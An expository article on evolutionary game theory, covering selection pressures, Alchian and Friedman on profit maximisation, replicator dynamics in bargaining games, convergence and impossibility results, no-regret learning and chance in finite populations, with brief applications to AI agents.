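# Selection pressures on beliefs and bargaining strategies among interacting agents

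## What selection is and what it is asked to explain

Selection is a process in which some traits spread through a population while others die out, because the agents that carry them differ in how long they last or how often others copy them. Biologists use the idea to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings. Economists and game theorists have used it to explain business habits, bargaining strategies and beliefs, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, which developers retrain, copy and retire. The idea appeals to people outside biology because it can explain orderly behaviour that the members of a population never planned and may not understand.

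Game theorists have a particular use for such an account because their central concept, the Nash equilibrium, often picks out too many outcomes. In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each player gets depends on what the others do. A strategy is a plan for playing the game, and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

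### Too many equilibria

The trouble shows up in a simple bargaining problem called the demand game. Two players each claim a share of a prize without knowing the other's claim. If the two claims fit within the prize, both players get what they claimed; otherwise both get nothing. Suppose one claims 60 per cent and the other 40. Neither can gain by changing their claim alone, since asking for more would leave both with nothing and asking for less would get them less, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of 50 and 50, 90 and 10, and every other pair of claims that exactly uses up the prize. Even two claims to the whole prize form an equilibrium, since a player who alone asks for less still gets nothing.

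A version of the game with only three possible claims shows why intelligent players often cannot reason their way to a single answer. The entries are the payoffs to the player on the left.

| Own claim | Partner claims 1/3 | Partner claims 1/2 | Partner claims 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three claims is the best response to a partner who claims the rest: 2/3 against 1/3, 1/2 against 1/2, and 1/3 against 2/3. A rational player can therefore justify any of them, and two rational players who each expect the other to claim 1/3 will both claim 2/3 and get nothing.

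A player's best claim depends on her prior, meaning the probabilities she holds before she sees the evidence. Suppose she is sure that her partner will not claim 1/3, and puts probability q on a claim of 1/2 and the rest on a claim of 2/3. Claiming 1/2 then brings her q/2 on average, while claiming 1/3 brings her 1/3 for certain. She should claim 1/2 if q is above 2/3 and 1/3 if it is below. She cannot derive q from the rules of the game or from her own rationality. She can try to work out her partner's reasoning, but the partner's claim depends on a prior about her, and the regress has no obvious end.

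Selection offers another way to make a prediction. A large population plays the game repeatedly, agents copy those who do well, and the analyst observes which claims remain. No agent needs a prior or even needs to know the rules. But the analyst has to specify who copies whom, how strongly they respond to success, and what the population looked like at the start, and her prediction may depend on any of these.

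### What has to be in place

Selection in this sense requires three things. The agents must differ from one another (variation). Their differences must persist, or pass to whoever copies or replaces them (heredity). And the differences must affect how many survivors or copies each kind of agent leaves behind (differential propagation). These conditions can be met without genes. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, an early attempt to apply the idea to markets, Alchian (1950) matched heredity with the imitation of successful firms, mutation with innovation, and natural selection with positive profits. He also pointed out that imitation can produce innovation by accident, since a firm that copies a rival badly may pick up a new feature, profit from it, and be imitated in turn.

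Heredity is the easiest requirement to overlook. If every trader chose a new trading rule at random each morning, yesterday's winners would be no more likely than anyone else to trade well today, and no rule would spread, however large the profits were. Differential propagation can also be misread, because some agents outlast others by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses coins once a second, eight hours a day, until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century might also have survived by luck, and an observer cannot tell without knowing how many firms started out and what risks they ran.

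Fitness is the quantity that governs survival or copying. It may differ from what the agents want. If a chain's head office spreads the practices of whichever branch has the highest sales, then sales are the fitness of those practices, even if the staff care about short hours and the owners about profit. Much of the theory assumes that fitness equals the payoff in the game, but this assumption about how copying works can be false.

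A selection pressure is a systematic link between a trait and how often people or processes keep, copy or reinforce whatever has that trait. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines selection pressures more broadly, as forces that shape the evolution of biological or artificial systems by influencing how those systems adapt to their environment. It identifies gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's AI systems. Developers and users apply another after training, when they keep some agents and discard others based on their performance.

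Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing is able to adapt. Two trading programs with fixed code might compete for every contract. If nobody updates the losing program or replaces it with a copy of the winner, no trait becomes more common, and the competition gives no basis for predicting what later programs will be like.

The separation also works in the other direction. In an example from Alchian, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They took nothing from the others and had no idea where the petrol was. An economist who knows which road has the stations can still predict where the traffic will be, and if someone moves the stations to a different road, she can predict the new pattern even though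 no traveller has changed course.

### Firms that behave "as if" they maximised profit

Alchian questioned the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought it made no sense as a guide to action when the future is uncertain, because each course of action then leads to a range of possible profits. One investment may have both a higher average return and a greater chance of ruin than another, and it is meaningless to ask which of the two ranges is the maximum. He argued that economists could give up the assumption and still keep most of their predictions, because the market would sort firms regardless of what their managers were thinking.

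His best example concerns wages. Suppose that wages rise, and every businessman who answers a survey says he has not adjusted his workforce. An economist who predicted that firms would use less labour seems to have been wrong. But firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls, even though no firm has changed its methods. Selection explains this change in the population, but it does not explain any particular firm's decision, and the firms may not have made one.

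In this account, a firm need only make a positive profit against its actual competitors to survive. Alchian compared this to a race, in which somebody comes first even if all the runners are loafing.

Milton Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion in 1953. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue on evolutionary theories of the firm, sets out his argument and calls it the extreme form of the logic. Friedman argued that, whether the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour is habit, chance or anything else, the firm prospers and acquires the resources to expand when that behaviour happens to coincide with rational and informed maximisation, and loses resources when it does not. He concluded that economists may treat business behaviour as if their theory described it correctly, and need not worry about how managers really decide. *Evolutionary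 Logics* observes that Alchian's version is milder, because he claimed only that survivors will be better than their rivals.

How far apart the two claims are depends on what firms have tried. For Alchian, the prevalence of a type of behaviour reflects both the probability that some firm adopts it and the probability that it proves viable once adopted. He saw no good reason to think that behaviour with a high probability of being viable must also have a high probability of being adopted. Selection acts only on the methods in use, so if no firm has found the best production method, the best of the existing ones will spread, and the industry may settle well short of the maximum. Gradual improvement does not necessarily close the gap. Alchian illustrated this with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach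 the top of the mound.

The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a dissertation finished in 1964, using formal models of an imaginary industry under economic selection. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the project as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would pick out maximisers.

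The three requirements of selection suggest some of those circumstances. Friedman allowed that chance might determine what a firm does. Suppose a firm happens to choose the profit-maximising output this year and grows as a result. If chance determines its output again next year, the firm is no more likely than any other to choose well. The behaviour has not spread, because it was not heritable. It also fails to spread if successful firms do not expand, for example because their owners spend the profits.

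Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics* describes Carroll and Harrison's models of competing organisations, which were calibrated to empirical research and took very long to approach a steady state. In many cases, a weaker strategy that gained an early foothold held out against a stronger one.

Even with enough heredity and time, selection may not favour firms that maximise profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms with market power, whose choices affect their rivals' profits. Such a firm can depart from profit maximisation in a way that hurts its rivals more than itself. For example, a price war might reduce the firm's profit by 1 and its profit-maximising rival's by 3. The price war makes the firm less likely to survive, but it also improves the firm's position relative to its rival. If survival depends on relative position, the profit maximiser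 may be the one that disappears.

The as-if argument is therefore best read as a conditional claim, and the main task is to establish its conditions. Winter wanted a theory of the firm that economists could use to determine when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption. We can likewise ask when selection will lead agents to behave as though they were in a Nash equilibrium, and answering that requires an explicit model of how strategies spread.

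### The arithmetic of copying

The standard model is the replicator dynamics, a rule by which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Write x_i for the share of agents who use strategy i, f_i for their average payoff, and f̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. Then:

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (f_i − f̄)

If a tenth of the population uses a strategy with a payoff of 0.5 and the average payoff is 0.4, the strategy's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or one percentage point per unit of time. The x_i in front of the bracket represents heredity, because the more agents use a strategy, the more there are to copy or to reproduce. It also keeps a strategy with a share of zero at zero, however well the strategy would have done. The equation therefore incorporates Alchian's point that success comes only from what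 somebody has tried, since it describes sorting among existing strategies and leaves out the invention of new ones. For separate generations, a common version of the rule multiplies each share by f_i/f̄, so a strategy with twice the average payoff doubles its share in one step.

The payoffs f_i vary because how well a claim does in the demand game depends on which claims the other agents make. As a strategy spreads, it can therefore remove the conditions that made it successful. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Hammond and colleagues list animal conflict, human cooperation and honest signalling among the things researchers have used it to explain.

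The replicator equation gives only the net result of a great many individual changes. A second model describes the changes one at a time. Pick an agent at random, let her look at another randomly chosen agent, and let her copy that agent's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the payoff gap is the other agent's payoff minus her own. The number β is the selection intensity: it sets how strongly a difference in payoff changes the chance of copying. At β = 0 she ignores payoffs and copies half the time. With a gap of 1/6, which separates a payoff of 1/2 from one of 1/3, she copies with probability 0.54 if β is 1 and with probability 0.84 if β is 10. At β = 100 she is practically certain to copy. She may also copy someone who is doing worse than she is, though a high β makes that rare.

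The two models give nearly the same dynamics when the population is large and β is small. Users of strategies i and j observe each other at a rate proportional to x_i × x_j, and some agents switch in each direction. For small β, the probability of switching to the better strategy exceeds the probability of switching to the worse one by roughly β/2 times the payoff gap. Adding up these net flows over all the other strategies gives (β/2) × x_i × (f_i − f̄), which is the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. In a small population the two models agree less closely, because a good strategy can die out by chance if enough of its users happen to copy worse ones.

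The concept of selection intensity applies to AI agents with little change. Hammond and colleagues use the term both for how quickly agents take up the successful behaviours of their peers and for how quickly users adopt or drop agents and developers replace them. They consider it crucial for predicting outcomes. Researchers can measure it, but their measurements typically hold only for the population and domain they studied.

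Both models describe movement. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test, in 1973, for the strategies at which movement can stop for good. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once nearly everyone uses it, does better than any rare alternative. Write π(S, T) for what a user of S earns against a user of T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two things holds:

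- T earns less than S does against users of S, so that π(T, S) < π(S, S); or
- T matches S against users of S, with π(T, S) = π(S, S), but falls behind against users of T, where π(T, T) < π(S, T).

While T is rare, almost everybody meets users of S, so the comparison in the first line usually decides whether S passes the test. If S and T do equally well against S, the rare encounters with T break the tie. Any strategy that passes the test is a best response to itself, so a population that uses it is in a Nash equilibrium. Some Nash equilibria fail the test, so it can shorten a list of equilibria.

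### Three claims, two destinations

In the three-claim version of the demand game, agents meet in random pairs and each claims 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy). A modest agent always earns 1/3, because her claim and her partner's never add up to more than the whole. A fair agent earns 1/2, or nothing if her partner is greedy. A greedy agent earns 2/3 from a modest partner and nothing from anyone else.

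If a third of the population makes each claim, the average payoffs are 1/3 for the modest, 1/3 for the fair (who get half in two-thirds of their encounters) and 2/9 for the greedy. The population average is 8/27. One step of the generational rule multiplies the modest and fair shares by 9/8 and the greedy share by 3/4, so the new shares are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

Fair agents now meet fewer greedy partners, so the fair payoff rises to 0.375 while the modest payoff stays at 0.333. After the second step the shares are about 0.38 modest, 0.43 fair and 0.19 greedy, and from then on the modest share falls along with the greedy share. By the tenth step 94 per cent of the population makes the fair claim, and the population is moving to equal division, where everyone earns 1/2.

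If the starting shares are instead 0.45 modest, 0.10 fair and 0.45 greedy, the modest earn 0.333, the greedy 0.300 and the fair only 0.275, because nearly half of the fair agents' meetings end in deadlock. After one step the shares are 0.48, 0.088 and 0.432, and after six steps only about 4 per cent of agents make the fair claim. The population ends up half modest and half greedy, and both groups earn 1/3, less than the 1/2 that everyone would earn under equal division. A quarter of all meetings are then between two greedy agents, who get nothing, and another quarter are between two modest agents, who leave a third of the prize unclaimed. Selection does not correct this, because copying responds to differences in payoff within the population, and a lone agent who switched to the fair claim would earn only 1/4.

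The fair claim does better than the modest one exactly when greedy agents make up less than a third of the population. The player with a prior faced the same threshold earlier, when she chose between claiming a half and claiming a third. The agents in this model have no beliefs, but the composition of the population plays the same role as her prior.

The stability test agrees with these results. Against fair opponents, a fair claim earns 1/2, a modest claim 1/3 and a greedy claim 0, so the fair claim is evolutionarily stable. Neither of the other claims is stable alone, because a fair or greedy newcomer does better than the residents of an all-modest population, and a modest newcomer does better than the residents of an all-greedy one. But a strategy of claiming 1/3 half the time and 2/3 the other half is also stable, and it corresponds to the half-and-half population. When agents cannot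 tell who is supposed to give way, the unequal equilibrium, with 1/3 for one player and 2/3 for the other, becomes that population.

In one more equilibrium of this kind, half the population is modest, a sixth is fair and a third is greedy. All three claims earn 1/3, so nobody gains by changing alone. But with a few more fair agents, the fair claim earns more than the others and the population moves towards equal division. With a few fewer, the population moves towards the wasteful mixture. A theorist who relies on selection can therefore rule this equilibrium out. To choose between the other two, she has to know where the population started. The set of starting populations that end up at an outcome is called that outcome's basin of attraction.

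## When selection leads to an equilibrium and when it does not

In the three-claim demand game, the replicator dynamics took one population to equal division and another to an even mixture of modest and greedy claims. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If a population follows the replicator equation and starts with every strategy present, it can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, though it may never settle.

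### What the convergence theorems prove

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), a survey of the mathematics, collects four results sometimes called the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. A rest point is a population composition that does not change once reached. An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is her only best response.

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
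- Every strict Nash equilibrium attracts all populations that start close enough to it.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point, meaning one that populations stay near if they start near it, is a Nash equilibrium.

The proofs rely on little more than the growth rate f_i − f̄. In a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use is a best response, so all of them earn the same payoff, which is therefore the average, and no share changes. At a strict equilibrium, the resident strategy earns more than any alternative. Payoffs change only slightly when the population changes slightly, so the resident strategy still earns more near the equilibrium, and the share of every alternative shrinks.

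To prove the result about paths, suppose a population were converging to a state that is not an equilibrium. Some strategy would earn more than the average there, say by 0.1. Once the population was close enough to that state, the strategy would earn at least 0.05 more than the average from then on, and its share would keep growing by at least 5 per cent per unit of time. This is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1, so the population was not converging to that state. The same reasoning shows that a rest point outside equilibrium is unstable, since a few newcomers with the better strategy multiply and move the population away from it.

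The demand game shows that the results do not hold in reverse. A population in which everyone claims 2/3 is at rest, because there is no other claim to copy, but it is not in equilibrium. The mixture of one half modest, one sixth fair and one third greedy is an equilibrium, but it is not stable.

According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the theorem holds for any smooth rule of imitation under which the better paid of two strategies always has the higher growth rate. But it does not guarantee that a population will converge, so researchers who need to know have to check. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the replicator dynamics to programs that play games on behalf of their owners. It draws 1,000 starting populations at random, runs each for 100,000 units of time, and compares the final state with the state at the halfway point. A run counts as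 converged only if the programs' shares of the population have stopped changing and no program earns noticeably more than the average at either time.

Strict equilibria are also guaranteed to attract only populations that start close enough, and this result does not establish whether a particular population does. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test that uses only the payoffs and the starting shares. In one example, two populations play a game in which both sides earn 2 if they coordinate on a particular action, and otherwise play rock-paper-scissors. At the start, 96 per cent of the first population coordinates but only 10 per cent of the second does. Coordinating is therefore a poor choice in the first population, and its share of coordinators begins to fall. The test nevertheless proves that both populations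 end up coordinating, because the second moves towards coordination fast enough to reverse the decline in the first. If both populations start with fewer than a third coordinating and divide the rest equally among rock, paper and scissors, coordination dies out.

In games where each side has two actions, Hirota's test can identify the whole basin of attraction. In random games with more actions, the region it certifies shrinks rapidly. This does not show that the basin itself shrinks, because a starting point that fails the test may still lead to the equilibrium.

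Some games guarantee convergence. If two players always receive the same payoff, the population's average payoff rises along every path until it can rise no further. Bargainers rarely have such aligned interests. When the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that a rest point is stable and attracts nearby states only if it is a strict equilibrium. The half-modest, half-greedy mixture is therefore no longer stable in this sense once agents can condition their claims on being a buyer or a seller.

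### Populations that go round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which selection may never settle at an equilibrium. The winner gains *b*, the loser loses *a*, and a tie gives both players zero. The entries are the payoffs to the player on the left.

| Own move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −a | b |
| Paper | b | 0 | −a |
| Scissors | −a | b | 0 |

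The only Nash equilibrium has a third of the population making each move. Whether a population gets there depends on the sizes of a and b, and a short calculation shows how. Multiply the three shares together. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and it is close to zero when one move has nearly vanished. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, adding f_i − f̄ over the three moves gives

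growth rate of the product = (b − a) × (1 − 3S),

where S is the sum of the products of the shares taken two at a time. S equals 1/3 when the shares are equal and is smaller everywhere else, so the last bracket is never negative.

If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the three shares rises and the population spirals in to equal shares. If the two amounts are equal, the product never changes. A population that starts with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors has a product of 1/32, so it can never reach equal shares, where the product is 1/27. At the start (with a = b = 1), the payoff is 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. Paper spreads until the payoff for scissors becomes positive. Scissors then spreads until the payoff for rock becomes positive, and the population eventually returns to its starting point and repeats the cycle. If a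 loss subtracts more than a win adds, the product falls towards zero and the population swings outwards, coming ever closer to all rock, all paper and all scissors in turn.

Averages over time can hide this cycling. When a = b, the population's average payoff is always zero, so each move's share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff. Every share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so each move's payoff must average zero over the cycle, which happens only if the three average shares are equal. An economist who pooled a long run of data would therefore find each move used a third of the time and might conclude that the population was in equilibrium, although on any given day one move had a higher payoff than the others. When a loss subtracts more than a win adds, Hofbauer and Sigmund describe how even the running average keeps moving around a triangle.

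Simulations of the replicator dynamics can produce chaos when there are four strategies. Cycling in rock-paper-scissors is mild by comparison, because an analyst can still predict what the population will do next.

Engineers have tried to stop the cycling by changing what agents respond to. In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026), agents respond to a filtered record of payoffs instead of the current payoff alone, and populations near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors then converge to it. A follow-up, *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026), shows that a related rule can restore local stability in any game with smooth payoffs, but the population settles at a logit equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. In a logit equilibrium, better strategies are more common but worse ones remain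 in use. Under this rule, a Nash equilibrium that uses every strategy is a rest point only if all the strategies have equal shares of the population, which is true in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games.

### Bad strategies that survive

We might still expect a population that doesn't reach equilibrium to drop strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against every possible population. No rational player would use such a strategy, whatever she believed about the other players.

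The replicator dynamics eliminates strategies that always earn less than some other strategy. If a strategy always earns at least 0.01 less than another, the ratio of its share to the other's falls at a rate of at least 1 per cent per unit of time, even if the population is cycling, and the strategy dies out. This result depends on agents finding strategies by copying one another, which means they seldom take up a strategy that few others use.

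In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) show that a strictly dominated strategy can survive when agents can find strategies for themselves. Their example uses the Smith dynamic, in which an agent considers every alternative, however rare, and switches to a better one at a rate proportional to the gain. They begin with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers an agent's payoff by more than a win raises it, so the population cycles. They then add a twin of scissors that earns the same payoff as scissors, and lower the twin's payoff slightly. Scissors now strictly dominates the twin, yet from most starting points the twin's share of the population keeps returning to more than one sixth.

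The feeble twin of scissors survives because the population keeps cycling. When paper is common, scissors and the twin both do better than paper, so paper users switch to each at nearly the same rate. Users of the twin could do slightly better by switching to scissors, but the gain is so small that few do. Before they have all switched, rock becomes common and drives out both. The next wave of paper then brings the twin back. A strategy can thus survive because it is often better than what agents are currently using, even though it is never the best choice.

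The general theorem is that for every deterministic rule meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives. The rule must respond smoothly to payoffs and shares. Growth must be positively correlated with payoff whenever the population is out of equilibrium. The population must not come to rest outside a Nash equilibrium. If an unused strategy is a best response, some agents must begin to use it. The theorem does not cover the replicator dynamics, because it never introduces unused strategies, but Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that a rule can be arbitrarily close to the replicator dynamics and still meet all four conditions. Dominated strategies are therefore not guaranteed to disappear if agents nearly always imitate but very occasionally pick a strategy for themselves.

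Dominated strategies can survive even when agents only imitate one another. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) attributes earlier survival results to a bias towards rare strategies, which innovative rules have and standard imitation lacks. Imitation can also have this bias, for example if an agent looks at several others, lists the different strategies she sees, and considers each one equally regardless of how many people use it. The paper shows that reasonable forms of imitation that favour either rare or common strategies can let dominated ones survive, sometimes even when the difference in payoff is not small.

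In all these cases, dominated strategies survive only while the population's mix of strategies keeps changing. If the mix converges, payoffs become constant, agents have time to find the better alternative, and the dominated strategy disappears. Non-convergence and the survival of dominated strategies therefore tend to occur together, and an analyst who has not established convergence cannot safely assume that agents will avoid even obvious mistakes.

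### Could a better rule always reach equilibrium?

The failures so far belong to particular rules, but in 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that no rule in a large class, called uncoupled dynamics, reaches equilibrium in every game. Under these rules, a player's adjustments may depend on her own payoffs and on what everybody is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. The result holds even among games that have only one equilibrium.

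Two markets can differ only in the buyers' payoffs and have different equilibria. Under an uncoupled rule, sellers who observe the same behaviour in both markets must adjust in the same way, even though reaching equilibrium may require different adjustments. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call the restriction to uncoupled rules a strong assumption. It is a natural assumption for selection, however, because sellers who copy successful sellers respond to what sellers earn and not to the buyers' profits.

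Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction. They let a player's adjustments depend on anything about the current state of the game, including everyone's payoffs, as long as the rule is deterministic and players at a Nash equilibrium stay there. Their theorem concerns a two-player game in which each player has three actions. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
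| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Ties are common in this game. For example, if the row player chooses Top, the column player earns 1 from either Left or Right, and every mixture of the two gives an equilibrium. These sets of equilibria join to form a closed loop with six sides.

The proof then uses the fact that the set of all mixed strategies has no hole in it. If every path ran steadily downhill to the loop, this set would have to match, in a precise topological sense, a thin tube around the loop. That tube has a hole through the middle, as the loop does, so the two cannot match and no such rule exists.

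The result depends heavily on the definition of "steadily downhill". Milionis and colleagues require a measure of progress that falls along every path outside equilibrium and has the same value everywhere on a connected set of equilibria. Their informal summary, that any dynamics will fail to converge from certain starting points, suggests more than they prove. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and going straight to it converges in every game and from every start. In the game above, this rule violates the stricter definition because some of its paths run from one part of the loop to another, so the measure of progress would have to fall along the way yet be equal at both ends.

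The example is also degenerate, meaning that it relies on exact ties that almost any small change in the payoffs would break. Milionis and colleagues prove that every non-degenerate game has a convergent rule. Their further result for approximate equilibria still holds when the payoffs change slightly, but it requires the stronger assumption that players also stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

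The rule "go straight to the equilibrium" is useless as a model of selection because somebody must first find the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a convergent rule can be easy to follow, meaning that players can compute each step in a reasonable time, even if they need a vast number of steps. They conjecture that an easy rule that converges in every game can exist only if there is also a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. So far they have proved a weaker version, for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress, and the proof relies on a similar assumption about which problems are hard.

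Copying a successful neighbour takes almost no computation, so if the conjecture is right, no deterministic selection process of this kind can be relied on to reach equilibrium in every game. How often such processes succeed in the games that people and firms actually play would remain an open question.

Randomness can avoid some of these results. Milionis and colleagues note that players who jump to random strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though it may take an extremely long time. Random rules also have limits. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), with four or more players, no simple rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody mixes strategies) in every game that has one.

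Another response is to change the prediction. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose predicting the set of states to which a population can keep returning, allowing for arbitrarily small nudges. This set includes cycles as well as rest points. In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, however, every state with all three moves present lies on a cycle, so the prediction excludes none of them.

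### What learning without regret guarantees

Theorists can also accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. A player's regret is what she would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what she actually earned. She learns without regret if her average regret per round shrinks to zero or below.

The replicator equation has this property when we read it as a learning rule, with x_i as the probability that a player gives to action i. The growth rate of x_i is the payoff to action i minus the player's average payoff. The sum of these growth rates over time is both her total regret for not having always used i and the total rise in log x_i. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, that rise is at most −log x_i(0), where x_i(0) is the initial probability. If she starts with equal probabilities on three claims, her total regret therefore never exceeds log 3, or about 1.1, however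 long she plays and whatever her opponent does. Over a thousand rounds, her average regret is at most about 0.0011 per round.

As Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues recall, if all players learn without regret, the record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. In symbols, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

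E[u_i(a)] ≥ E[u_i(a′, a_−i)],

where u_i is the player's payoff, a is the combination drawn from the distribution and a_−i is the other players' part of it. In a Nash equilibrium the players also choose independently of one another. A coarse correlated equilibrium allows their choices to be linked, for instance because they react to the same history.

The demand game shows how weak this is. Suppose two players bargain for 300 rounds. In 100 rounds the first claims 2/3 and the second 1/3, in another 100 they swap claims, and in the remaining 100 both claim 2/3 and get nothing. Each player earns 100 in total. Against the same opponent's claims, a player would also have earned 100 by always claiming 1/3, but only 50 by always claiming 1/2 and about 67 by always claiming 2/3. Neither player has any regret, although they deadlocked in a third of the rounds and either could have gained in those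 rounds by claiming 1/3 instead.

The guarantee also applies only to the accumulated record of play. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the impossibility paper, reviews research showing that averages over time can behave well while day-to-day play cycles or is even chaotic. A forecaster who knows that agents learn without regret can therefore bound their long-run earnings but cannot infer what they will do tomorrow.

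### Chance in finite populations

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. In a finite population of N agents, a strategy can spread by luck even if it is no better than the others. Suppose one agent adopts a new strategy that earns the same payoff as the old one, and agents keep copying each other at random. Eventually everyone's strategy will trace back to a single agent in the original population. Each of the N agents is equally likely to be that agent, so the new strategy takes over with probability 1/N.

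We can compare this with a strategy that is better. Take 100 agents who all make the modest claim of 1/3, and let one of them switch to the fair claim of 1/2. With no greedy agents about, the payoff gap g stays at 1/6. Agents copy each other by the rule with selection intensity β from the previous section. At every stage, a loss of one fair agent is then e^(−βg) times as likely as a gain of one, and the chance that the fair claim takes over works out as

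(1 − e^(−βg)) / (1 − e^(−Nβg)).

The table shows this chance, together with the chance for a newcomer who earns 1/6 less than everyone else.

| Selection intensity β | Better newcomer takes over | Worse newcomer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 0.92% |
| 1 | 15% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 81% | practically never |

At an intensity of 0.01, a new strategy whose payoff is 50% higher than its rival's is barely more likely to take over than one with an equal payoff, so payoffs are almost no help in predicting which newcomers will succeed. At an intensity of 1, bad newcomers almost certainly fail, but most good ones fail too, because a lone agent may switch back before anyone copies it. The outcome depends roughly on the product of the population size N, the selection intensity β and the payoff gap. If this product is well below 1, the outcome is mostly chance.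 A slight advantage can therefore be decisive in a population of a million but irrelevant in one of fifty. *α-Rank*, a method for evaluating AI agents, uses such takeover probabilities to estimate how much time a population would spend with each strategy.

Chance can also produce a stable pattern that looks like the work of selection. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this without end. The share of red balls always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither colour has an advantage, though someone who found an urn that had been 80 per cent red for years might suppose that red did. A second urn run in the same way would probably settle at a different share.

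A small but steady inflow of the other type can undo this kind of lock-in. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, the share of red always approaches one half, whatever the early draws were. An analyst therefore needs to know how variants arise as well as how agents copy them.

### Behaviour that selection rarely tests

Even a population that converges to a Nash equilibrium may contain habits that selection has barely affected. Copying depends on payoffs, and plans for situations that never arise (off-path behaviour) have no effect on payoffs.

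The standard example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a prize, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own payoff should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer very little. Yet there is also a Nash equilibrium in which proposers offer half because responders would refuse anything less. Refusing a lower offer would mean giving up a share of the prize, but responders never have to do this because proposers offer half.

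Suppose that proposers can offer half or a quarter of a sum, and that all responders accept half but some refuse a quarter. Offering a quarter earns more than offering half only if fewer than a third of responders would refuse it. Responders who refuse low offers earn less on average than those who accept them, by a quarter of the sum multiplied by the share of proposers who make low offers. The pressure on responders to stop refusing therefore disappears as low offers disappear.

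Suppose proposers and responders both follow the replicator dynamics, and half the proposers make low offers at the start. If 80 per cent of responders initially refuse low offers, those offers die out, and about 70 per cent of responders would still refuse one at that point. If only 40 per cent initially refuse, refusal falls below one third while low offers are still common, and low offers take over. Selection can therefore lead to either equilibrium, including the one that depends on a threat no self-interested responder would carry out.

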